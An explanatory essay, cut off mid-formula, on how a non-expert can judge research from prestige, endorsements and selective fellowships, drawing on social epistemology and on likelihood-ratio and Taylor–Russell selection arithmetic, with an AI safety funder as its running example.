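# Judging research by prestige and social proof

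## The problem: judging research one cannot evaluate

Judging research by prestige and social proof means inferring its quality from where the authors work, who approves of them and which programmes admitted them, without evaluating the work itself. Prestige is how highly people regard a person, institution or venue, deservedly or not. Social proof is treating other people's approval of something as a reason to approve of it too. Funders, employers and journalists rely on both, and so do researchers whenever they judge work outside their own specialty.

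Suppose a funder has money for one of two proposals in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and a week to choose. The first applicant wants to build a tool that detects, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model is concealing something. The second wants to prove limits on what any such tool could detect. The funder, an economist by training, can follow both summaries, but she cannot tell whether the second proposal's central theorem is a real advance or a textbook exercise, or whether the first applicant's pilot data mean anything. She does know that the first applicant works at a famous university, and that a researcher she has heard of wrote in support of the second, who once held a competitive fellowship. Each of these facts is a proxy, a sign that she uses in place of evaluating the work. She is a novice, which here means anyone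 who cannot evaluate the work at hand, however much they know about other things.

### Researchers are novices too

Scientists who evaluate other researchers can have this difficulty too. *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility* (Hrynaszkiewicz et al., 2026) covered 485 biologists who had recently served on grant, hiring or promotion committees. Ninety per cent rated it very or extremely important to judge whether a candidate's research is credible, but only 38% were very or extremely satisfied with their ability to do so. For spotting fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, the figures were 84% and 20%. More than half (57%) said they normally use at least one of three proxies for credibility: the reputation of the author or laboratory, the reputation of the journal, or the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. Only 1–2% relied on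 these proxies alone for any given aspect of credibility, since most respondents also read the methods and looked at the figures. The sample was not random, and over three quarters of it came from one publisher's mailing lists. The 57% may well be too low, because committee members know they are not supposed to judge a paper by its journal.

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a person B who has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a claim. B has not carried out the inquiry behind the claim, and may lack the training or even the talent to do so. B cannot assess A's evidence and may not be able to understand it. Hardwig argued that B's belief can still be rational. A complex culture contains far more knowledge than any one member could check, so if second-hand belief were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew,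 which he thought absurd.

He also rejected the obvious remedy, which for the funder would be to spend her week reading up on the research. He thought people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than people who defer to experts. A patient whose doctors disagree, for example, should not read a little medicine and then diagnose himself. This argument seems right for the theorem in the second proposal, but it applies less clearly to the budget.

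Hardwig's main example is a 99-author paper in *Physical Review Letters* on the production of charmed particles. One of the authors, William Bugg, told Hardwig that making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five geographic groups, went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that showed charm. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

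Hardwig admitted that the case was extreme, but it is less so now. SCORE, a large programme that tested published claims in the social and behavioural sciences, produced one paper with 292 authors and another with 491, as the Center for Open Science reported in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Scientists who don't work in big teams also depend on one another. Scientists rarely repeat one another's experiments unless the result matters and something about it looks wrong. Hardwig observed that most footnotes are appeals to authority, and that an expert is an expert partly because he so often "takes the role of the layman within his own field".

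Hardwig was less reassuring about how B can find out whether A is any good. A layman may catch the obvious quacks by asking the right questions, but beyond that he has to ask other experts. B then trusts a third person, C, to know whether A's reasons are any good. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up the harder case of a novice whose two experts contradict each other. Like the novice, the funder has to rank people whose reasons she cannot evaluate, although her applicants do not contradict each other.

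### What "quality" may mean

Before asking whether a proxy tracks quality, a novice needs to know which quality she wants. Research is sound if its evidence and reasoning support its conclusion. It is important if much would follow from its being right, and original if nobody had done it before. It is clear if a reader can find out what the researchers did and why. Papers often have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a paper can be sound but unimportant, or original but wrong. The novice should be somewhat wary of clarity, because it is the quality she can most easily see for herself and she may let it stand in for the rest.

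Citations can track one aspect of research quality and miss another. Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters, in *Citations, Citation Indicators, and Research Quality*, argue that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, and that there is no evidence that they reflect soundness, originality or value to society. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) compared citation counts with quality scores for 87,739 journal articles across 34 subject areas of the UK's national research assessment, and found a positive correlation in every academic field, though a very weak one in some. This result is compatible with the first paper's argument, because the assessors consider rigour, originality and significance together and, as the higher-education policy site Wonkhe points out, do not score each separately, so the correlation could come from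 significance alone.

The evidence is worse for soundness alone. According to *Pandora's Box*, a short research digest, papers in leading psychology, economics and general science journals that later failed to replicate had drawn more citations than papers that replicated. A finding replicates when a new study of the same question, with new data, gives a similar result. A funder who chose among those papers by citation count would have done slightly worse at picking sound ones than by choosing at random.

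Even soundness has several aspects, and the SCORE researchers tested three of them. When they ran the same analysis on the same data, they got at least approximately the published result for 74% of 143 papers. When independent analysts made their own reasonable choices about how to analyse the data from 100 papers, 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result. When teams gathered new evidence to test the findings of 164 papers, about half replicated. The Center for Open Science reports that the programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

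Traag (2025) points out that research quality is unobservable, so researchers can only test a proxy for it against another stand-in, such as a panel's scores or the outcome of a replication. A proxy can predict panel scores but not replication, so the claim that it "predicts quality" means little unless one knows which measure the researchers used.

Proxies also differ in what they describe. A university's reputation describes an institution, a publication record a person, and a referee's report one piece of work. The funder has to decide about one piece of work. If she starts from the university's reputation, she must judge the applicant by the average of their colleagues and then the proposal by the average of the applicant's projects, losing information at both steps.

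*A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) estimated how likely each of 14,126 papers from six leading psychology journals was to replicate. Papers by authors with more career publications and citations tended to have higher estimates. The prestige of the author's university made no difference, nor did citations to the paper itself. That would favour the author's record over the institution's name, but the estimates came from a machine-learning model, and nobody had repeated most of the studies. SCORE later tested three other automated methods of predicting replication and found none consistently effective, so this result is only suggestive.

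### Three families of proxy

The funder's three facts are of different kinds. The applicant's famous university is an example of institutional prestige. The letter from the researcher she has heard of is a peer endorsement, as are citations, recommendations and votes. The fellowship is a selective programme, meaning a fellowship, school or residency that judges its applicants and admits a small share of them.

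The selective programme that people in AI safety mention most readily is MATS, a funded research fellowship of about ten to twelve weeks. It pairs fellows with mentors in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), security and governance. Its summer 2026 cohort, the largest up to then, had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* announcement.

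All three families are versions of Hardwig's longer chain, in which B relies on C's opinion of A. Goldman accordingly counts degrees and professional accreditations as a form of agreement by other experts. But what C looked at varies a lot. The university's hiring committee looked at a career, perhaps ten years ago and in a different subject. The letter-writer may have read the proposal closely, or may simply like the applicant. The mentors at MATS, who rank the people they would like to work with, looked at applications before the research existed. The funder therefore cannot assume that anyone in these chains examined the proposal on her desk.

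The same caution applies to figures institutions publish about themselves. MATS states that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that its research has been cited more than 17,000 times. These figures help in judging whether MATS is worth funding, but they are hardly any help in judging whether one former fellow's proof is correct.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

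To see how much the letter of support should count, suppose the funder's field produces 100 proposals a year, of which 20 are sound. Half of the sound proposals and one in ten of the unsound ones carry an endorsement from a well-known researcher.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Not endorsed | 10 | 72 | 82 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is how common good work is in the group before any particular evidence comes in, here 20 in 100. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An endorsement turns up in 50% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones, so its likelihood ratio is 5. The two combine by multiplication, provided that one works in odds:

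odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Before she sees the letter, the odds that a proposal is sound are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by 5 gives 5 to 4, the same as the 10 to 8 in the top row of the table. An endorsed proposal therefore has a 56% chance of being sound. For a proposal without a letter, the chance falls from 20% to 12%.

The likelihood ratio and the base rate matter equally, and people tend to quote neither. If half of the unsound proposals had also come with a letter, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the letter would be worthless as evidence, even though half of the sound proposals still had one. "Many good researchers have this endorsement" is therefore no argument until one knows how many poor ones have it. In a field with a higher base rate, where 50 of 100 proposals are sound, the same letter would accompany 25 sound proposals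 and 5 unsound ones, so a proposal with a letter would have an 83% chance of being sound.

Fifty in a hundred is close to one measured replication rate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the SCORE paper on replication, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues found that 49.3% of their 164 papers replicated by the usual test, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Under twelve other criteria, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A failed replication doesn't necessarily mean that the original was poor, because the new study may have been badly designed or unlucky. The papers in the study had already been reviewed and published. A funder reading raw proposals faces a different pool, probably with a lower base rate, though nobody has measured it.

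Hardwig would have objected to calling the letter evidence. On his account, B's reasons show only that A knows what he is talking about and don't strengthen the case for the claim itself. In the arithmetic above, the letter counts as evidence of soundness if its likelihood ratio exceeds 1. Hardwig allowed that the dispute depends on what one means by "evidence". His main point, that an endorsement is worth something only because of what the endorser knows, holds under either definition. A letter from someone who has not read the proposal and knows nothing else about the work has a ratio of about 1, however famous the signer is.

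The funder has to ask how much each proxy should change her opinion, given the pool it came from and what the people behind it looked at. Other funders are reading the same letters and recognising the same names, and in the table above ten of the twenty sound proposals have no endorsement. What happens to those ten, and to the value of an endorsement, when every funder relies on endorsements?

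## The case for and against trusting reputation

Copying can reduce the value of an endorsement only if the endorsement had some value to begin with. Hardwig thought that novices have to rely on experts, and later described their trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman wanted to show that it need not be, and asked what evidence novices could have for believing one expert over another.

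Goldman distinguished experts from reputational experts, whom many people take to be experts, rightly or wrongly. An expert holds far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions about it. Prestige is enough to make someone a reputational expert, so a novice needs to know how often reputational experts are also experts.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

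Goldman called a statement esoteric if only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can tell too. In the proposal to prove limits on detection tools, the central theorem is esoteric for the funder, while the size of the budget is exoteric. An esoteric statement can become exoteric over time. In 2000, only astronomers could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

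Most of the statements that carry an expert's argument are esoteric, so the novice needs other evidence. Goldman listed five sources:

1. the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts with one side or the other
3. appraisals by people who judge expertise, including the credentials they award
4. the experts' interests and biases
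5. the experts' track records

Arguments give a novice limited help in choosing between experts, because she can seldom judge the premises or how well they support the conclusion. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman considered reasonable but inconclusive evidence of greater expertise. He was warier of relying on quick, polished replies, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Agreement from other experts helps only if they are not repeating one another.

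Researchers' interests are often the easiest thing to look up. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of the company-funded ones. This difference doesn't prove bias, since companies may mainly fund research on their more promising drugs. But a novice learns very little from hearing that a company-funded report didn't reach an unfavourable conclusion, because 95% of them don't.

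Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence about which experts to trust. A novice who can't judge a prediction when it is made can wait until the outcome is clear and then see who was right. Some successes, such as landing a spacecraft on the moon, are so unlikely to come from guesswork that they convince people who have no idea how the experts did it.

### What a credential certifies

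Goldman treated credentials as a form of agreement by other experts, because established members of a field certify trainees who share their fundamentals. The trainee must have mastered the methods those members consider fundamental and must know, or at least believe, the propositions they consider fundamental. A doctorate therefore shows that some members of the field found that the candidate agreed with them on the basics.

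An affiliation or an acceptance can't be more reliable than those basics. Even if a school of astrology failed half its students, its diplomas would certify only agreement about astrology. Goldman cited Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which cast serious doubt on their expertise despite their heavy use of credentials.

A credential also doesn't mean that anyone agreed with its holder's later claims. The committee that hired the funder's first applicant, for example, was not agreeing that the proposed tool will detect concealment.

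Goldman avoided the circle of experts vouching for experts by starting from a track record. If novices have verified that a few people are experts, they can infer that the people those experts trained or vouched for have similar knowledge. He added that some experts are better than others at passing on what they know, and some are stricter about whom they certify. A credential is therefore at most as reliable as the track record it traces back to, and less reliable if the experts in between taught poorly or certified people too easily.

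### The argument for deferring

The positive case for trusting reputation has four premises. "Selectors" here means anyone who hires, admits, publishes or endorses.

1. Selectors can tell good work from bad.
2. They try to select good work.
3. The novice can see their verdict.
4. The novice's own reading of the work is less reliable than their verdict.

If all four are true, the novice should give the selectors' verdict more weight than her own reading.

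Selectors' ability is easy to overrate. Fewer than half of the biologists surveyed by Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues were highly satisfied with their own ability to judge researchers, though most were presumably judging people in or near their own field. Past ability may also not last. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, notes that certificates and awards mainly reflect past expertise. His example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Anyone who relied on Duesberg's record would have trusted him on that question.

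Selectors may also be looking for something else. Grundmann points out that reviewers accept papers they consider important and well argued, without necessarily believing the conclusions. An admissions panel may prefer the applicants who will gain most from the training, and a university may prefer those who bring in grants. Goldman worried most about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may get used to overstating their evidence to outsiders, and a novice won't discover this by asking someone else in the field.

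Outsiders usually see only part of the verdict. The funder can see that a fellowship admitted the second applicant, but not whom it turned away, how close the decision was or what doubts the panel had.

The claim that novices read less reliably than selectors seems the safest of the four, at least for esoteric questions. The philosopher Michael Huemer built an argument on a similar claim in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). A person facing a disputed public question can adopt the view most experts hold, suspend judgement, or study the arguments and decide. Experts usually know more and have thought about the question for longer, so a person who studies the arguments will either agree with them and gain nothing by it, or disagree and probably be wrong. Huemer concluded that thinking for oneself is often irresponsible, because one knows a more reliable method is available.

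Grundmann goes further and thinks that a layperson who has recognised an expert should set her own reasons aside altogether, since they could only lead her away from a better judgement. That seems too strong. Suppose the funder reads the proposals herself and likes 60% of the sound ones and 50% of the unsound ones. Her liking a proposal has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, compared with 5 for the letter of support in the earlier example. If her mistakes are independent of the letter-writer's, she can multiply the two ratios to get 6. An endorsed proposal then has a 60% chance of being sound if she likes it and a 50% chance if she dislikes it, compared with 56% before she read it. Grundmann would be right if the letter-writer had already taken into account everything she noticed. Otherwise, her reading deserves a small weight.

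### Anderson's criteria for laypeople

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was more optimistic than Goldman. She wanted criteria that anyone with a high-school education and a web browser could apply, and she began with a ladder of expertise:

- laypeople
- people with a first degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied specialty
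- scientists with doctorates in other fields
- scientists from other fields with relevant skills, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics
- scientists with doctorates in the field
- scientists who regularly publish in it
- scientists whose findings other experts build on
- leaders of the field

The weight that laypeople should give to testimony rises with each step, and rises most steeply over the last three.

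Anderson also asks whether the expert is honest and answers critics. Conflicts of interest, faked data and misquoted opponents count against honesty. Refusing to share data also counts against an expert, as does repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. In her example, a man who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to the modern whale, and the man repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that he hasn't answered. However, he would have passed this test if he had made up an answer, such as that two of the animals were reptiles.

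Finally, the layperson should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson cites a survey of the peer-reviewed literature on climate change in which 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. A simple web search was enough to find this. The method works well for climate science, where nearly all of the thousands of researchers accept the same answer. Where there is no consensus yet, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement.

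### The objection that novices cannot apply the criteria

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these criteria are appropriate and that people already use them. But he argues that a novice cannot use them to settle a lasting dispute, because applying them properly takes the expertise she lacks.

To judge whether agreement among experts means anything, an outsider must know whether the experts depend on one another too much. But scientists have to depend on one another. A biologist, for example, takes much of evolutionary theory on trust and ignores lines of research that her colleagues have abandoned. The right amount of trust differs between subfields, and only an insider can tell what it is.

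Track records are also hard to judge when experts disagree about what happened. Levy cites research that linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, and other research in which overall deaths tended to fall during recessions. If specialists can't settle how a past recession affected mortality, a novice can hardly score anyone's predictions of that effect. People with strong credentials can also appear on both sides of a dispute. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to campaigns that spread doubt about established science, and such campaigns have founded their own institutions and awarded their own prizes.

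Levy then compares the novice to an expert who judges a question in someone else's field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Such experts are usually unreliable, even though they are clever and well trained. The novice also judges questions in a field she doesn't know when she decides which scientists depend too much on their colleagues, or whose funding has distorted their results. She has less training than the trespassing expert, so she is at least as unreliable. Once she realises this, she has a reason to withdraw her judgement.

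According to Levy, the criteria can only extend trust that a person already has. Someone who trusts the mainstream universities extends that trust to their professors, and someone who trusts a rival set of institutions does the same with theirs. Both check credentials, and the one who ends up with false beliefs may have checked just as carefully but started from worse sources. Levy therefore thinks that advice to novices is mostly wasted effort, and would rather improve the signals they receive. He compares this to the trade associations and stock exchanges that developed when buyers no longer knew their sellers personally.

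Levy's best point is that the disputes that last are the ones in which the criteria don't help. If one side had plainly better credentials or a plainly better record, most people would have noticed and the dispute would be over. But his argument doesn't cover many ordinary decisions. The funder's applicants are not fighting a public controversy, and nobody is running a campaign to deceive her, although both applicants have reason to look good. She also doesn't need a criterion that creates trust from nothing. A likelihood ratio slightly above 1 would help her a little, and Levy gives reasons to think that people can manipulate the criteria but no measurement showing that they are worthless. He does give her a better question to ask about the famous university, which is whether she already had good grounds for trusting it on this subject.

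### Fields in which only experts can recognise experts

Goldman's chain of credentials has to start with a verified success, and some fields may not have one. Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if evaluating its experts requires expertise in that field. An island has no test of expertise that outsiders can apply, and no link to another field that has such a test. Car repair isn't an island, because anyone can hear whether the engine starts. Nguyen suggests moral and aesthetic judgement as plausible islands.

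Islands are dangerous because errors there can compound. A person with slightly poor judgement picks a teacher with the same flaw, learns from that teacher, and then uses the lessons to pick the next one. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. He thinks expert testimony can still be useful on an island, because novices have some means of finding experts there.

The same thing could happen to a selective programme. Suppose its founders have a mistaken idea of what good research looks like, and no outside test would reveal the mistake. They will admit applicants who share the idea, and some of them will later select applicants themselves. Each decision could be honest and careful, and each acceptance would be a genuine credential in Goldman's sense, since it would reflect agreement with the programme's experts. The programme could become prestigious without anyone discovering that its research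 was bad.

### The debate over epistemic modesty

Lewis (2017) argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that the novice should defer to experts even when she has a strong opinion of her own. He thinks that in most cases people should pay almost no attention to the view they find most persuasive, and should instead adopt the view that an idealised consensus of experts would hold.

Lewis argued for deferring to others in a 2018 debate with Oliver Habryka, a developer of the discussion forum LessWrong. They spoke at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. When Habryka brought up Iraq's alleged chemical weapons, Lewis asked the audience to imagine a stranger who has searched the web for two hours and decided that Iraq has none. The stranger's opinion should hardly move anyone, because many people have studied the question for longer.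 Lewis concluded that you should give just as little weight to your own two hours of searching.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, took a very different view in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017. He argued that one can often predict where experts will fail by asking whether anyone who could correct a mistake would gain by doing so. Share prices are hard to beat because traders make money by correcting them. Central bankers don't lose money when their policy is wrong, so Yudkowsky felt able to side with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Lewis usually answers complaints about biased experts by asking whether the person complaining is any less biased. That is a good question, but Yudkowsky's method depends on judging incentives correctly rather than on being free of bias. According to Levy, judging incentives takes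 expertise of its own.

Habryka agreed in principle with much of what Lewis said but objected to how people would apply it, since they would first have to decide who the experts are. Lewis himself gave an example of this difficulty. Most philosophers lean towards atheism, but philosophers of religion, who have thought most about whether God exists, lean towards belief, perhaps because believers are more likely to choose the subject. Lewis admitted that people can adjust their choice of experts until they get the answer they wanted.

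Habryka and Lewis also agreed that social standing and accuracy differ. Both were willing to prefer superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests, to intelligence analysts of higher status. They disagreed about how common good judgement is outside the recognised expert groups, and whether one can spot it without a public record. Habryka thought that even modest differences in method, such as whether a person makes quick numerical estimates, matter a great deal. He would sometimes trust a friend whose reasoning he knew well over a professor whose reasoning he had never seen. Lewis asked how carefully Habryka had checked the records of the people he trusted in this way. This seems the right challenge, because people also rate a friend's reasoning more highly when they share its faults.

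Habryka made the stronger point that how readily one can dismiss an amateur depends on how well the field's methods have worked. If someone claims to have disproved the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, one can dismiss him at once, because mathematicians have proved that the standard axioms can't settle it. Habryka would have given an amateur with a claim about Iraq a 20% or 30% chance of being right, because he knew of no large class of experts who reliably answered such questions correctly.

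Deference also slows a group's learning if everyone practises it. A reader's comment on Lewis's essay describes an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each mixing a personal observation with the average of the guesses so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. Calculation confirms this. If nobody defers, the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the typical error of a single observation. If everyone after the first person bases 90% of their guess on the average of earlier guesses, the final average still has about two-thirds of the error of a single observation.

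Lewis's answer is to keep two probabilities for each claim. A person might judge a claim 80% likely on their own assessment, but believe it at 60% after taking other people's views into account. They should usually report the 80%, because others can then combine it with their own evidence without counting anyone's opinion twice. Keeping two numbers also addresses Habryka's worry that a mathematics student who accepts every axiom on authority will never become a great mathematician, since the student can argue hard against an axiom while still believing that the textbook is probably right.

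A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a summary of Lewis's essay, argues that if experts on knowledge think some people should be less modest, a strictly modest person would have to agree and become less modest. This argument defeats modesty as a rule without exceptions, but Lewis defended modesty only for most cases.

### Judging work in a young field

AI safety has few settled results, so the funder can't look up a consensus. Anderson would have her suspend judgement. That is sensible advice about what to believe, but it doesn't tell her what to do with the money, and funding neither proposal is still a choice. Anderson's ladder also works less well here, because the leaders of a young field may just be the people who joined it first.

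Goldman and Levy both give her a reason to rely on older fields where she can. Few predictions in AI safety can be checked yet, so a credential from the field has little verified success behind it. Mathematicians have a much longer record of checking proofs. If an unknown mathematician has read the second applicant's theorem and a famous safety researcher hasn't, she should trust the mathematician on whether it is correct. Lewis would agree, since the mathematician is the relevant expert.

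Nguyen's two conditions help her see where this stops working. Engineers can test the first applicant's tool by training a model to conceal something and checking whether the tool catches it, so whether the tool works isn't a question on an island. Whether a proof of the limits of such tools would make AI any safer is much closer to being an island question. Deferring modestly to the experts wouldn't give her a confident answer, because they haven't agreed on one. Habryka would have her look at how the people who recommend the work reason, and Yudkowsky would have her look at whether any of them would lose by being wrong. She can do a little of both, but she can't verify the result.

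The funder should therefore give much less weight to a famous supporter's opinion on whether the work matters than to a competent reader's opinion on whether it is correct. Even a competent reader's approval is worth little if that reader approves of nearly everything, so the funder also needs to know how selective these judges are and how often they are wrong.

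## How much a selection tells you

The funder's second applicant once held a competitive fellowship. How much this should raise the funder's opinion of the applicant depends on the fellowship's acceptance rate and on how closely its panel's judgements match candidates' real quality. The acceptance rate is easy to calculate from the number of applications and places. The panel's accuracy is much harder to measure, because nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done as fellows. A simple model shows how the two numbers combine.

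### A model of selection

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places. Let q be an applicant's true quality as a researcher, measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, and suppose q follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Then about two-thirds of applicants are within one standard deviation of the average, and about one in 44 is more than two standard deviations above it.

The panel can't see q. It reads an application and gives it a score s, which partly reflects q and partly reflects noise, such as a generous referee or a tired reader:

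s = r × q + √(1 − r²) × noise

The noise is unrelated to quality, q, and has the same mean and standard deviation, so the score, s, has them too. The number r is the correlation between score and quality. At r = 1 the panel's scores match quality exactly, and at r = 0 selecting by score is no better than choosing at random. The best estimate of an applicant's quality is r × s. If r is 0.5, applicants who score two standard deviations above the mean are, on average, only one standard deviation above it in quality.

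The panel admits the top share p of the scores. Let c be the score at the cut-off and φ(c) the height of the bell curve at that point. Adding up s × φ(s) over every score above c gives exactly φ(c), and dividing by p turns this total into the average score of the people admitted. Multiplying by r converts the average score into average quality:

average quality of the admitted = r × φ(c) / p

Since all applicants together average 0, the rejected must balance the admitted:

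average quality of the rejected = −r × φ(c) / (1 − p)

When 5% of applicants are admitted (p = 0.05), the cutoff c is 1.645 and φ(c) is 0.103, so φ(c) / p is 2.06. If r = 0.5, admitted applicants average 1.03 standard deviations above the applicant mean, and rejected applicants average 0.05 below it.

These averages don't show how many of the best applicants got in. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, published tables for employers that give the share of selected people who will turn out satisfactory, given the share selected, the share of satisfactory people in the pool, and r. If "satisfactory" means belonging to the true top 5%, and the panel admits 5%, that share is 24% at r = 0.5. So about 12 of the best 50 applicants are among the 50 fellows, and the panel has rejected the other 38.

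| r | Average quality of admitted | Average quality of rejected | Share of true top 5% who get in | Share of admitted who are above the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06 | −0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | −0.05 | 24% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | −0.03 | 14% | 74% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 50% |

The last two columns use a formula from *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to statistical software. The formula divides the probability that an applicant clears both the score and quality cut-offs by the probability that the applicant clears the score cut-off. Recomputing the top-5% figures this way gives 24.4% and 14.3%. The guide also includes a warning to treat the bell curve as an assumption. If a few researchers are far better than everyone else, missing three-quarters of the top 5% is a greater loss than the table suggests.

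Taylor and Russell reported that the tests employers used in the 1930s usually had an r between 0.2 and 0.5. A fellowship panel may do better, but reviewers disagree about the same work often enough that r is unlikely to be close to 1.

The two men, who worked for the Western Electric Company, wanted to show that such tests were more useful than statisticians thought. By the usual measure of the time, a test with an r of 0.5 was only 13% as good as perfect prediction. But if an employer uses a test with that r to hire the top-scoring 30% of a pool in which half are satisfactory, 74% of those hired will be satisfactory. In the fellowship model, a panel with r = 0.5 raises average quality half as much as a perfect panel would. The 13% is how much a score reduces the error in predicting one person, while the half is a gain in the average of a whole group. The fellowship wants a good cohort,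 so even a mediocre panel serves it well. The funder is judging one former fellow, so the lower figure is closer to the truth for her.

### Low acceptance rates and rejections

A low acceptance rate doesn't show that a panel is accurate. A lottery with 1,000 tickets and 50 prizes has an acceptance rate of 5%, and its winners are no better than its losers. A panel that admits 5% of applicants with r = 0.3 looks four times as selective as one that admits 20% with r = 0.5, but the people it admits have a lower average quality (0.62 versus 0.70).

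A fellowship can also lower its acceptance rate without changing whom it admits. If it advertises widely and attracts another 1,000 applicants whom the panel quickly rejects, the same 50 people get in, but the rate falls from 5% to 2.5%.

Rejection is weak evidence. At r = 0.5, the panel admits 24% of the true top 5% and 4% of everyone else, so admission has a likelihood ratio of about 6. It rejects 76% of the best applicants and 96% of the others, so rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.79. Rejection therefore lowers an applicant's chance of being in the top group only from 5% to 4%, because 38 of the 950 rejected applicants belong there. At r = 0.3, the chance after rejection is 4.5%.

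You learn even less from a missing credential when the person may never have applied for it. Suppose the field has 5,000 researchers, of whom 1,000 applied, and that applicants were neither better nor worse than the rest. Of the field's best 250 researchers, 50 applied and 12 received the fellowship. The other 238 are among the 4,950 people without it, so someone without the fellowship has a 4.8% chance of being in the top 5%. If the funder knows that a person never applied for the fellowship, she learns nothing from its absence. Her first applicant already has a position at a famous university and may have had no reason to want a training fellowship.

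### From a person to a paper

To judge a fellow's proposal from the panel's score of the fellow, the funder also needs w, the correlation between a researcher's general quality and the quality of one piece of their work. If the panel's errors about the person are unrelated to how this piece differs in quality from the person's usual work, the correlation between the panel's score and the quality of the piece is r × w.

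No one knows w for AI safety research, but 0.5 will serve as an illustration. Differences between researchers would then account for a quarter of the variance in quality among papers (variance is the square of the standard deviation), and differences among papers by the same person would account for the rest. If r is also 0.5, the panel's score has a correlation of 0.25 with the quality of a single paper. Papers by former fellows would average 0.52 standard deviations above the papers of all applicants, half the advantage the fellows themselves have. By Taylor and Russell's tables, about 12% of the fellows' papers would be in the top 5%, and 30% would be worse than the average applicant's paper. If r were 0.3, these figures would be 9% and 37%.

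The calculation changes if the panel read the same work the funder is judging, because its opinion is then direct evidence about that work. It also changes if the fellowship made its fellows better researchers, an effect the model leaves out.

A credential predicts the quality of a body of work better than the quality of one paper, because good and bad luck partly cancel out across papers. With the same r and w, the panel's score would correlate at 0.44 with the average quality of ten papers by one person, almost as strongly as with the person's general quality. An employer who expects someone to stay for years can therefore give more weight to a fellowship than a journalist can when deciding whether to report one result.

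### The applicant pool

All the averages so far are relative to the people who applied. A researcher one standard deviation above the average applicant may be excellent or mediocre, depending on who applied.

Taylor and Russell's tables show how much this matters. Suppose "satisfactory" now means able to do useful research, and keep the panel at r = 0.5 and the acceptance rate at 5%. If 5% of the applicants are satisfactory, 24% of the fellows will be. This rises to 59% if 20% of the applicants are satisfactory, and to 88% if half are. Even a much worse panel, with r = 0.3, would get 74% satisfactory fellows from the strongest of these pools. A fellowship may therefore have good fellows mainly because good people apply to it.

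The value of r also depends on how varied the applicants are, because a panel with a given amount of noise finds it harder to rank people who are nearly alike. If the applicants' quality were only half as spread out, with the same noise, r would fall from 0.5 to 0.28. Admission would then raise an applicant's expected quality by about 0.29 of the original standard deviations, compared with 1.03 before. So when weak candidates rule themselves out and only strong ones apply, the funder may learn little more from admission than from a serious application. She would still be right to think well of the fellows, but she should think almost as well of the people the panel rejected.

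### Group averages and individual people

The funder could respond to all this by putting the fellowship aside and reading the proposals herself. But her own reading is noisy as well, and a noisy reading makes the average of the group more useful. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out a formula that the economist Edmund Phelps had proposed in 1972 for employers who can't see how able a worker is. Such employers know a test score and which group the worker belongs to. Their best estimate of the worker's ability is a weighted average:

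estimate = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × individual score

γ = variance of true ability / (variance of true ability + variance of noise)

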